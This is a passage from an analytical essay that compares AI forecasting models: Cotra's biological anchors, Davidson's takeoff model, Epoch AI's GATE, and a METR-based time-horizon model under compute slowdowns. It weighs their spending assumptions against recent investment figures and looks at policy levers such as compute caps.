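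Developers rarely publish what their largest runs cost, so the schedule can only be checked against estimates. Epoch estimates that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million. If that cost grew at the 3.5x a year listed on Epoch's dashboard, the largest run would have cost about $750 million in 2025 and $2.6 billion in 2026. Cotra's schedule gives $1 billion for 2025 and $1.4 billion for 2026. Her starting value looks good for a forecast made five years ahead, but the growth she assumed after 2025 already looks too slow.

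Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts peak annual spending at 0.4% of American GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo. The $720–740 billion that four companies planned for 2026 is about 2.4% of GDP. Cotra's ceiling applies to one training run, however, and capital spending covers much more. The comparison shows that private companies can finance AI on the scale of a national project, but not that any of them would spend so much on one run.

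Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. The largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. The retrospective uses John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later model to compare an assumed improvement of 30% a year with an actual 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7x a year, compared with the 3.6x that Cotra and Davidson had expected.

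On those figures, the error about algorithms accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in growth rates, measured in orders of magnitude. Spending, chip prices and the length of training runs account for the rest. If we instead multiply Cotra's own rates for the years after 2025, expected growth is only about 2.4x a year, and the error about algorithms accounts for a little over half of the gap.

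Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match an early system, AlexNet, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to the benchmark. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Even without Cotra's adjustment, halving every 16 months is only 1.7x a year, well short of 3x.

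Davidson's model gave a date of about 2030 when Crox put in updated numbers. This result doesn't validate the biological anchors, since nobody can check the compute requirement until someone builds the system. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the average of the anchors may have been plausible by luck.

### How the charge of determinism applies

Cotra fixed spending in advance, although it responds to revenue, competition and earlier results. That was a modelling error, but so far it has mattered less than the criticism suggests, because her schedule came close to the likely spending of 2025. Her fixed rate of algorithmic progress made the forecast less accurate than her fixed spending did. The two errors may be connected, however, since the investment boom may have paid for experiments that produced some of the progress she missed. If so, assessing them separately understates how much a model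 gains by letting algorithmic progress respond to spending.

The report explains its spending path better than a bare growth rate would. Readers can see whose cash, borrowing and market value lie behind the $100 billion, and they can enter another path. One reader's review of the *Draft report on AI timelines* praised it for letting people replace an input they disagree with and keep the framework. But Cotra moved from what a company *could* raise, which is a fact about its balance sheet, to what it would be "willing and able" to spend, which depends on directors, lenders and governments. The report has no way to represent a government that refuses permission.

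When Cotra released the draft, she called its estimates "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share its main charts in isolation. She also distinguished the year the compute becomes affordable from the year transformative AI arrives. Policy could matter most between those two years, because a developer may be able to afford a training run but be forbidden to start it.

The distinction also affects a common defence of the report. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but values the method for limiting the range of plausible dates. The method can do this for the date when a system becomes affordable to train. A latest plausible date for the system's arrival also requires an assumption about how long governments or developers might hold it back after that, and the model has no input for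 this delay.

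## GATE: investment chosen inside the model

Unlike Cotra, her Open Philanthropy colleague Tom Davidson made spending in his 2023 model respond to what AI can do. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he presents the question behind the model, whether human-level AI will appear suddenly or after years of systems nearly as capable. In his full report for Open Philanthropy, he asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them.

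### Davidson's trigger

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model combines Cotra's framework with economists' models of automation. Epoch AI wrote the code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where anyone can change the settings. In the model, AI takes over tasks gradually as effective compute grows. Spending on AI grows at one rate until AI can do about 6% of tasks. Davidson assumes that enough companies and governments then "wake up" to AI's economic and strategic potential, and spending grows faster.

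The wake-up date is endogenous because it depends on how quickly chips and algorithms improve. But Davidson set the 6% threshold, the growth rates before and after it, and the spending ceilings by hand. He did this separately for chips, the share of chips used in the largest training run, and research on hardware and software.

Firms in this model do not consider whether their next training run will pay for itself, which Davidson saw as a significant weakness. He suggested that progress could be slower if AI companies could not raise money for runs much larger than, say, $5 billion because they captured too little of the value they created.

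The trigger can also make the investment boom start earlier when a user assumes that full automation is harder. If the user raises the compute requirement for full automation above Davidson's estimate but leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, the model stretches the whole curve that links compute to automation, including the part below 20%. AI therefore reaches the 6% trigger sooner.

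### From dollars to automated tasks

Epoch AI's next model derives investment from an explicit goal. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) describes the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which links AI development to the world economy. Its six core contributors include Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize.

The first of its three modules converts money into effective compute. Money can buy chips, or it can pay for research on better chips and better algorithms. Both kinds of research follow the same equation:

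growth rate of efficiency = θ × E^(−φ) × R^λ

E is current efficiency, R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant that fits the equation to recent growth. By default, hardware efficiency starts out growing 27.5% a year and software efficiency 70%. With λ at 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only about 10%. The exponent φ allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about 20% for software and 5% for hardware. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches an assumed ceiling. Software improvements apply to every chip in use, while hardware improvements apply only to newly bought chips.

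Buying many chips at once is expensive, because factories and suppliers can't expand overnight. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost:

cost of new chips = V × [(1 + a × g)^χ − 1] / (χ × a)

V is the cost of the existing stock of chips at current prices, and g is the number of chips added in a year as a fraction of that stock. By default, a is two years and χ is 4. Doubling the stock in a year costs ten times V in GATE, but would cost only V if prices didn't rise with demand. About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete every year.

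The second module determines which tasks AI can do. Some of the effective compute goes into training the largest AI system, and the rest runs copies of it. Between a starting point and full automation, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards because running a system for longer can replace a larger training run on some tasks. C_full is 10^36.5 operations, which Erdil and colleagues take from Cotra's biological anchors. The default settings put C_start at roughly 10^30.5. Below C_start, AI can do only the 10% of tasks that the model treats as automated at the start. Above it, each tenfold increase in C automates about another 15% of all tasks.

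GATE uses the compute left over from training to run "digital workers". The number of workers on each task is the compute assigned to that task divided by the compute one worker needs to do it. By default, the hardest tasks need a billion times as much compute per worker as the easiest.

In the third module, people, digital workers and ordinary capital produce the world's output:

output = A × (combined labour)^0.65 × capital^0.35

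A is a constant, so technology outside AI doesn't improve. The formula for combined labour makes tasks complements, so a shortage of work on one task limits the value of the others. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Suppose AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantities and all workers moved to the other 70%. With the same capital, output would rise by at most 80%. If displaced workers couldn't move, it would rise by at most 43%.

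### The planner's choice

GATE has no companies or banks. A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, acts for a representative household. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides computing power between training and running AI. The aim is to maximise

the sum over all years of (discount factor) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η)

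where c is consumption per person. The discount rate is 5% a year, and η is 1.45, so extra consumption matters less as people become richer. A program starts from a guess at all these choices over 160 years and repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction raises the total.

Suppose the planner raises first-year spending on chips from $200 billion, about what major AI companies spent in 2024, to $300 billion. Because of the adjustment cost, the extra 50% buys only about 15% more new chips. Some of these chips make the largest training run bigger, which eventually lets AI do more tasks. The others run digital workers on tasks that AI can already do. Output rises, and the planner spends some of the increase on more chips.

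GATE's planner knows in advance how this loop will unfold and that full automation will be valuable later, so it spends heavily as soon as the simulation begins. Davidson's investors, in contrast, wait until AI can do 6% of tasks before they spend faster.

### What the default settings produce

Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), reports that AI investment may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in 2025. In the model, even with cautious assumptions about research, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year.

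Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) looked more closely at growth in the model in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Baumol effects held the economy back less than they had expected. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, requires 50–70% of tasks to be automated. The simple example above helps explain such fast growth. An 80% rise in output over three years would be about 22% a year, even before anyone added capital.

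The default run puts growth at 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They therefore tested three optional additions that make the model's forecasts more conservative. The first lowers the planner's estimate of what research will achieve, because real companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. The second makes investors uncertain about how much work AI will ever automate. The third keeps displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three switched on, growth is 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive only around full automation.

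This makes the growth result look fairly robust, but only to objections that GATE can represent. The model assumes that enough compute will eventually automate every task and that AI can replace people without robots or other equipment. Critics also object that it is too conservative, because it leaves out progress in other technologies and doesn't allow the usual kind of software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly without much more compute or economic growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that confident predictions in either direction are hard to defend.

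### The $25 trillion that nobody invested

According to Potlogea and Ho, GATE's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. The launch post put it at nearly $20 trillion a year and listed it among the model's "unrealistic predictions".

GATE's optimal investment for 2025, $25 trillion, is about 34 times the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned in capital spending for 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because the four companies also build things unrelated to AI, and other companies invest too. But doubling their total would still leave a 17-fold gap. If their spending kept growing 1.7x a year, as it has recently, it wouldn't reach $25 trillion until about 2033.

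The planner spends so much because full automation could capture much of the roughly $50 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. Suppose heavy spending brings full automation in ten years instead of eleven, and the extra year is worth the whole $50 trillion. Discounted at 5% a year, that is about $31 trillion today, more than the $25 trillion.

Uncertainty weakens this argument. If investors see only an even chance that automation will get that far, the same year is worth $15 trillion. Potlogea and Ho tested a similar case, in which the planner believes there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together with the lower estimate of returns to research, this cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still over $16 trillion.

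Lower expected returns to research made almost no difference on their own. This may be because the setting changes only the planner's expectations about research, and most of the money can still go into chips. A real chip buyer also captures only part of the benefit. If competition forces AI companies to sell digital labour cheaply, their customers gain much of the $50 trillion, and the companies have less reason to invest.

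Adjustment costs can't explain the gap by themselves, because GATE already includes them. With the default values, raising first-year spending from $200 billion to $25 trillion would buy only about four times as many new chips, even if all the money went into chips. The planner accepts this price because earlier automation is worth so much. GATE's equation lets the planner build faster by paying more, but real buyers may not have that option, because no payment this year can produce chips from a factory that will open in two years.

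Financing may be a larger obstacle. GATE's planner can move a quarter of the world's output into AI without borrowing, issuing shares or paying interest. The world saves about 27% of its output, so the default plan would use nearly all of those savings unless people consumed less. Most savings now pay for housing, roads and other businesses, and savers would have to agree to move their money. Interest rates would presumably rise as AI companies competed for that money, but GATE doesn't calculate interest rates.

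Potlogea and Ho add that investors may expect regulation or punitive taxes on AI profits, or may follow one another. They can't identify the main cause, and they accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Wachter and Wachter instead start from what companies actually invest and use a model of rare productivity booms to infer how much AI will contribute to growth. This method can't produce a gap between predicted and actual spending, but it depends on investors having good reasons for what they spend.

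GATE's spending forecast has been less accurate than Cotra's fixed schedule, although she was forecasting a much narrower quantity. Calculating an input inside the model avoids the error of treating it as fixed, but the equation used to calculate it can introduce a larger error.

### One planner for everybody

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and recommended it for publication in an economics journal. He praised its treatment of hardware and software, and its attention to limits on growth. He also explained that economists often use a planner because companies pursuing their own profits would follow the planner's path if markets were complete and competitive. The exception is where research benefits people who don't pay for it.

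AI development doesn't meet these conditions well. A few companies dominate it, and Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that GATE can't show how they would respond to one another. Golub pointed out that in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, companies may overinvest to secure a monopoly. AI research may also increase the risk of political instability or of losing control of weapons, and most of that harm would fall on people outside the companies. The planner doesn't count this harm either, because the household's utility in GATE depends only on consumption.

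Potlogea and Ho treat the $25 trillion result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, while noting that harms from AI count against this. GATE leaves out those harms, so the model can't be used to weigh them against the case for more investment. Its "optimal" investment is optimal for a world in which AI development is safe.

The planner also makes it hard to say who could choose differently. Once a user has set the parameters, GATE has one best path. A cautious board that cancelled a data centre or a government that refused a permit would move the world off that path, but the model represents neither. If Epoch's program finds a different path, that is a calculation error, and Erdil and colleagues include checks to catch such errors.

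### A tax, a cap or a delay

Users can still change the planner's circumstances. The table lists the settings that come closest to several policies.

| Decision | Nearest setting in GATE | What this leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax or subsidy on AI research | The planner's estimate of returns to research | Who receives or pays the money |
| Tax on chips | Fewer operations per dollar | Tax revenue, and purchases in untaxed countries |
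| Cap on training compute | A limit on the largest run, which the user would have to add | Evasion, and slower algorithmic research |
| Slower permits for factories and data centres | A longer adjustment time (the default is two years) | A refusal, since more money always buys more speed |
| Law that reserves some jobs for people | A belief that automation may stop at, say, 30% of tasks | The law itself, since AI in GATE can always automate everything in the end |

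The first row shows how imperfect these substitutes are. A company facing a tax on research knows it will pay the tax, whereas the planner in GATE underestimates what research will achieve, makes a plan for the whole simulation, and never revises it when research turns out better than expected.

The cap is the clearest test, and its effect can be roughly calculated from the default values. Suppose governments limit every training run to 5 × 10^25 operations, the size of the largest run at the start of GATE's simulation. Algorithms can still become 10,000 times more efficient before reaching their ceiling, and letting systems run for longer is equivalent to another 316-fold increase in training. Together these raise C to about 10^32.2, enough to automate roughly 35% of tasks. Elsewhere the paper gives a ceiling for algorithms that is ten times higher, which would raise the share to about 50%.

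A permanent cap at the 2025 level would prevent full automation in GATE, but not large changes to the economy. To allow full automation eventually, the cap would have to be at least 10^30 operations, or 20,000 times the 2025 level. These figures describe how far automation would eventually go. The dates would depend on how much the planner spent on algorithms once the cap was in place. The estimates probably understate the effect of a cap, because they assume it doesn't slow algorithmic research, which in GATE needs money but not experiments on large training runs.

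Erdil and colleagues say GATE could be used to study taxes on hardware and caps on training runs, but they report no results for either. Golub thought adding taxes and subsidies would be easy and could have large effects on timelines. Potlogea and Ho's follow-up focuses on growth and investment, and mentions regulation only as one reason why real investors might spend less than the planner.

### The dates when rerun

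The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the dates that Davidson's model and GATE give for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson's model gave 2040 with the settings he chose in 2023. With updated data, its median moves to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its median settings.

New data on compute and algorithms moved Davidson's date by about a decade, with no change to his investment rule. His model automates AI research task by task, which makes its dates sensitive to how soon AI can help researchers. The AI Futures Project describes GATE the same way, but in GATE research progress depends on how much the planner spends, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer.

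GATE's 2034 date also assumes far more investment than actually happened. Epoch AI's documentation calls the model's outputs conditional forecasts, not Epoch's own predictions, but a reader who sees only the year may not realise how much spending it requires. Lower investment could delay the date by less than the 34-fold gap between $25 trillion and $730 billion suggests. Starting from GATE's initial stock of chips, the smaller sum would buy about a third as many new chips as the larger one, though this shortfall would grow each year as the chip stocks in the two cases diverged.

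The compute requirement could move the date in either direction. Erdil and colleagues give a range of 10^33 to 10^41 operations, again based on Cotra's anchors. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks that AI can do, so an error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement changes that share by 45 percentage points.

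## METR's time horizon if compute growth slows

GATE includes an explanation of investment, but its predictions are far from what investors do. A modeller can instead let the user enter a path for compute, without explaining the spending behind it, and calculate the resulting date. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker did this in November 2025 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model predicts the time horizon, a measure of AI capability published by METR, the research non-profit where Becker works.

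### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human completion time rises. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

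In METR's original data, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Forecasters can extend this trend with very little information. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If the frontier horizon was 16 hours then and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in spring 2028.

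This calculation uses only a starting point and a doubling time, not compute. But developers' compute also grew roughly exponentially over those years, and the doubling time includes whatever that growth contributed. Extending the line therefore assumes either that compute will keep growing at its past rate or that something else will make up the difference, and the chart can't show which. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR's statistical method doesn't use release dates, so the exponential growth is a pattern in the results and has no cause built into it.

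### From compute to horizon

The derivation measures growth on a logarithmic scale, so halving a growth rate of 4x a year (two doublings) gives 2x a year (one doubling).

Whitfill and colleagues first assume that a system's horizon depends only on its effective compute:

horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

F can be almost any smooth function at this stage. How fast the horizon grows then depends on how fast the two factors grow and on the elasticity, which is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute:

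horizon growth = elasticity × (training compute growth + algorithmic growth)

The next equation makes algorithmic progress depend on experiments:

yearly gain in efficiency = constant × efficiency^(1−β) × experimental compute^λ

Here λ is the return to running more experiments, and β reflects how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve too fast for the growth in experiments, new ideas become scarce and progress slows. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. It settles at

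algorithmic growth = (λ/β) × experimental compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that when compute grows as fast as it has, half of any gap from this rate closes within months, so they ignore the adjustment period.

Finally, they assume that developers divide research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, and the equations combine into

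horizon growth = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × research compute growth

Horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, the elasticity must therefore have been constant too, which makes F a power law. If F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate the elasticity at about 0.454, and in an appendix they use 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these numbers, ten times as much research compute raises the horizon about 7.7-fold. This is a factor of 2.8 from larger training runs multiplied by a factor of 2.7 from the better algorithms that more experiments produce.

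The same numbers give a rough estimate of how a legal limit on training runs would affect the horizon. If training compute stopped growing but experimental compute grew as before, the horizon would grow at about 49% of its old rate. It would grow faster if developers moved compute from training into experiments. If all research compute stopped growing, the combined equation would give no horizon growth. That stop is too abrupt, because in the equation for algorithms, constant experimental compute still produces progress, though more and more slowly.

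### A slowdown worked through

The length of tasks that frontier systems can complete has recently doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, going from 16 hours to 167 hours, or one working month, takes 3.4 doublings, or about 13.5 months. If compute growth halves at the start, each doubling takes eight months and the same increase takes 27 months.

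The table adds two more distant milestones and a slowdown that begins after one year. The row for 80% reliability starts from an assumed horizon of three hours.

| Milestone | Compute growth continues | Halves now | Halves after one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working month, 50% reliability | 13.5 months | 27.1 months | 15.1 months |
| Working month, 80% reliability | 23.2 months | 46.4 months | 34.4 months |
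| Working year (2,000 hours), 50% reliability | 27.9 months | 55.7 months | 43.7 months |

A slowdown that starts in a year delays the first milestone by less than two months, because AI systems have made most of the progress toward it by then. It delays the other two by 11 and 16 months. A forecaster looking only one year ahead can therefore leave out compute growth without much harm.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

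The model predicts that if only training compute varies and algorithms stay the same, horizon plotted against compute will form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained in much the same way.

They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They then fitted one slope to the resulting 30 data points, letting each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those starting levels.

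The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same body of text, which left the bigger ones with too little data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the R² rose to 0.949. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, with an R² of 0.972.

This is reasonable support for a power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it doesn't test the part of the model in which experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, because the algorithms within each family were the same. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families. They used their results to estimate that algorithms improve 3.5x a year, which is close to other estimates, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 2x to 37x.

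### OpenAI's spending plan as the input

For their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues needed one developer's compute over many years, so they reconstructed OpenAI's research compute for 2018–2025 from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them.

The projection uses OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than it would on the trend.

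Diminishing returns make the delays longer. In the main version, OpenAI's projected slowdown delays a one-week horizon at 50% reliability by two years. With the curve that best fitted the Llama and Qwen data, the delay is seven years. The two curves fit past data almost equally well, but the choice between them changes the delay by five years, which is more than the entire delay in the main version.

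Whitfill and colleagues built a website where readers who doubt OpenAI's forecast can enter a different one, in dollars or in operations. Compute is therefore an intervention variable in this model, but a user who wants to represent a treaty or a recession must first estimate its effect on compute.

OpenAI has since changed the forecast. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, and by July the figure was $750 billion, as Hess (2026) reports in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A July presentation put spending on computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the $600 billion and $856 billion figures may not cover the same things, so some of the 43% increase may not be new spending.

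A rough calculation shows how much such a revision could matter. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending at roughly $13 billion a year in mid-2025. The calculation assumes that spending triples to $39 billion in 2026, in line with Epoch's more recent growth estimate, and then grows at a constant rate. Spending would have to grow 1.6x a year after 2026 to total $600 billion for 2026–2030, or 1.8x a year to total $856 billion. If operations per dollar improve 1.49x a year, compute grows 2.4x a year under the smaller plan and 2.7x under the larger one, compared with 4.5x in 2026.

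In the worked example, a time horizon of one working month then arrives after 23.6 months under the smaller plan and 20.7 under the larger one, instead of 13.5. The revision brings the milestone forward by about three months, but both plans still involve a marked slowdown. The spending totals also include chips that run AI systems for customers, so OpenAI could speed up research by serving fewer users without changing the total.

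OpenAI depends on others to carry out the plan. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, the company raised $122 billion in March 2026 and is on track to use it up by 2028. Its forecast also relies on revenue growing from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has ruled out a public share sale in 2026 because of AI safety concerns. A compute path based on a company's own plan therefore includes guesses about what customers, investors and partners will decide.

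### Did compute growth speed up too?

The derivation holds only if horizon growth was constant, and newer data suggest that it wasn't. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its task set, increasing it from 170 to 228 tasks and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times before and after the revision.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon growth per year, new tasks |
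| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

Horizons grew faster after 2024 on both sets of tasks, so the new tasks explain only part of the acceleration. The exact rates are uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and in March it corrected an error that had affected its measurements.

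On the new tasks, the horizon's logarithmic growth rate since 2024 is 2.2 times its rate since 2019. If the model is right and its constants haven't changed, compute growth must have risen by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so its compute would have had to start growing about 17x a year.

According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 2.2x between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Because computing also became cheaper, the growth in operations was 3.3x. Both figures are far below 17x, as are the 4.5x growth in the example above and the industry's growth of about 5x a year in training compute.

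Part of the explanation may be METR's scale. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI the longer they take people. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier systems crossed this easier range between 2023, when GPT-4's time horizon was under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour.

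That would make growth look unusually fast in 2023 and 2024, but it can't explain the growth since then. Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes. This implies a doubling time of under four months between the two models, and all of that growth was above the easy stretch. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, from 170 to 729 minutes, but the middle estimates don't show a return to a seven-month doubling time.

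New training methods may explain more of the acceleration. Developers have made large gains in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which a system practises on problems and learns from whether it succeeds. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for METR's tasks. If the acceleration came from one such method, it could fade once developers have fully exploited that method, even if compute keeps growing at the same rate.

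A forecaster who uses the model now has to choose which period's data to fit it to. When fitted to data since 2019, the model predicts about half as much horizon growth from a given rate of compute growth as it does when fitted to data since 2024. For near-term forecasts, this choice can shift the predicted date as much as halving compute growth does.

### When AI helps with the research

The model also rules out a software intelligence explosion. Researchers don't appear in its main equation for algorithmic progress, so even a million AI researchers would make no difference unless they had more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts apply only if compute is the bottleneck, or until a software intelligence explosion begins.

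An appendix adds human researchers to the model and assumes that labour can partly replace compute. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour could grow much faster. With the appendix's numbers, total research labour would have to grow about 6x a year to fully offset the halving of compute growth.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence on what AI contributes, based on 11 weeks of access to the company's staff and internal data. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed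 up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

This is evidence against the simple version of the model, in which only more experimental compute can speed up research, but it is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. The index covers tasks that are easy to score, and METR thinks progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. A doubling of speed is also not an explosion, which would require each improvement in AI to speed up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

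Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect in informal polls. They estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. Taken literally, this would be enough to offset a halving of compute growth. METR gave the answers little weight, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much.

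AI systems also remain weak at some of the work that research requires. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Horizons continued to grow exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. If so, AI may replace less research labour than the benchmarks suggest, and a compute slowdown would matter more.

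### Chips, power and buildings

A user of the model who expects compute growth to slow needs some idea of when and by how much. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that a slowdown was likely because larger projects take longer to build. It estimated how long a company must wait between planning an investment and using the result.

| Compute investment | Main constraint | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
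| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch expects investors to expand in steps, checking the returns from one step before paying for the next, so the delays accumulate. GATE's planner, by contrast, would invest $25 trillion at once. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing 2.2x a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch expects longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

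The later date implies that the dollar value of compute grows about 1.5x a year on average. If operations per dollar improve 1.49x a year in both cases, horizons would grow at about 70% of their earlier pace under Whitfill and colleagues' rule. They would reach one working month after about 20 months instead of 13.5. Epoch noted that training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their compute. That would leave a smaller share for experiments, so the model's assumption of constant shares would fail just as the slowdown began.

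Epoch's lead times depend on decisions as well as engineering. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Epoch thought a government could shorten lead times by paying for everything at once, as in a new Manhattan Project, and that companies could apply for permits before raising the money. It also accepted that each tenfold increase might add only four months to the lead time.

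By late 2026, growth in compute spending had not slowed at the largest buyers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It was faster than the 2.2x a year that Epoch had measured for OpenAI in 2025. Their spending was also growing faster than total sales of AI chips, so unless chip sales growth speeds up, the two companies can keep up this pace only by taking a growing share of the world's chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that supply covers only about 70% of demand, as 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. Broadcom, which is making OpenAI's first custom AI chip, expects land, power and finished buildings to determine when new capacity becomes available. OpenAI has contracts with the cloud company Oracle for 6 gigawatts of data centres, most of them still in development. Oracle plans to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders for its own expansion, so OpenAI's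 compute also depends on their willingness to fund it.

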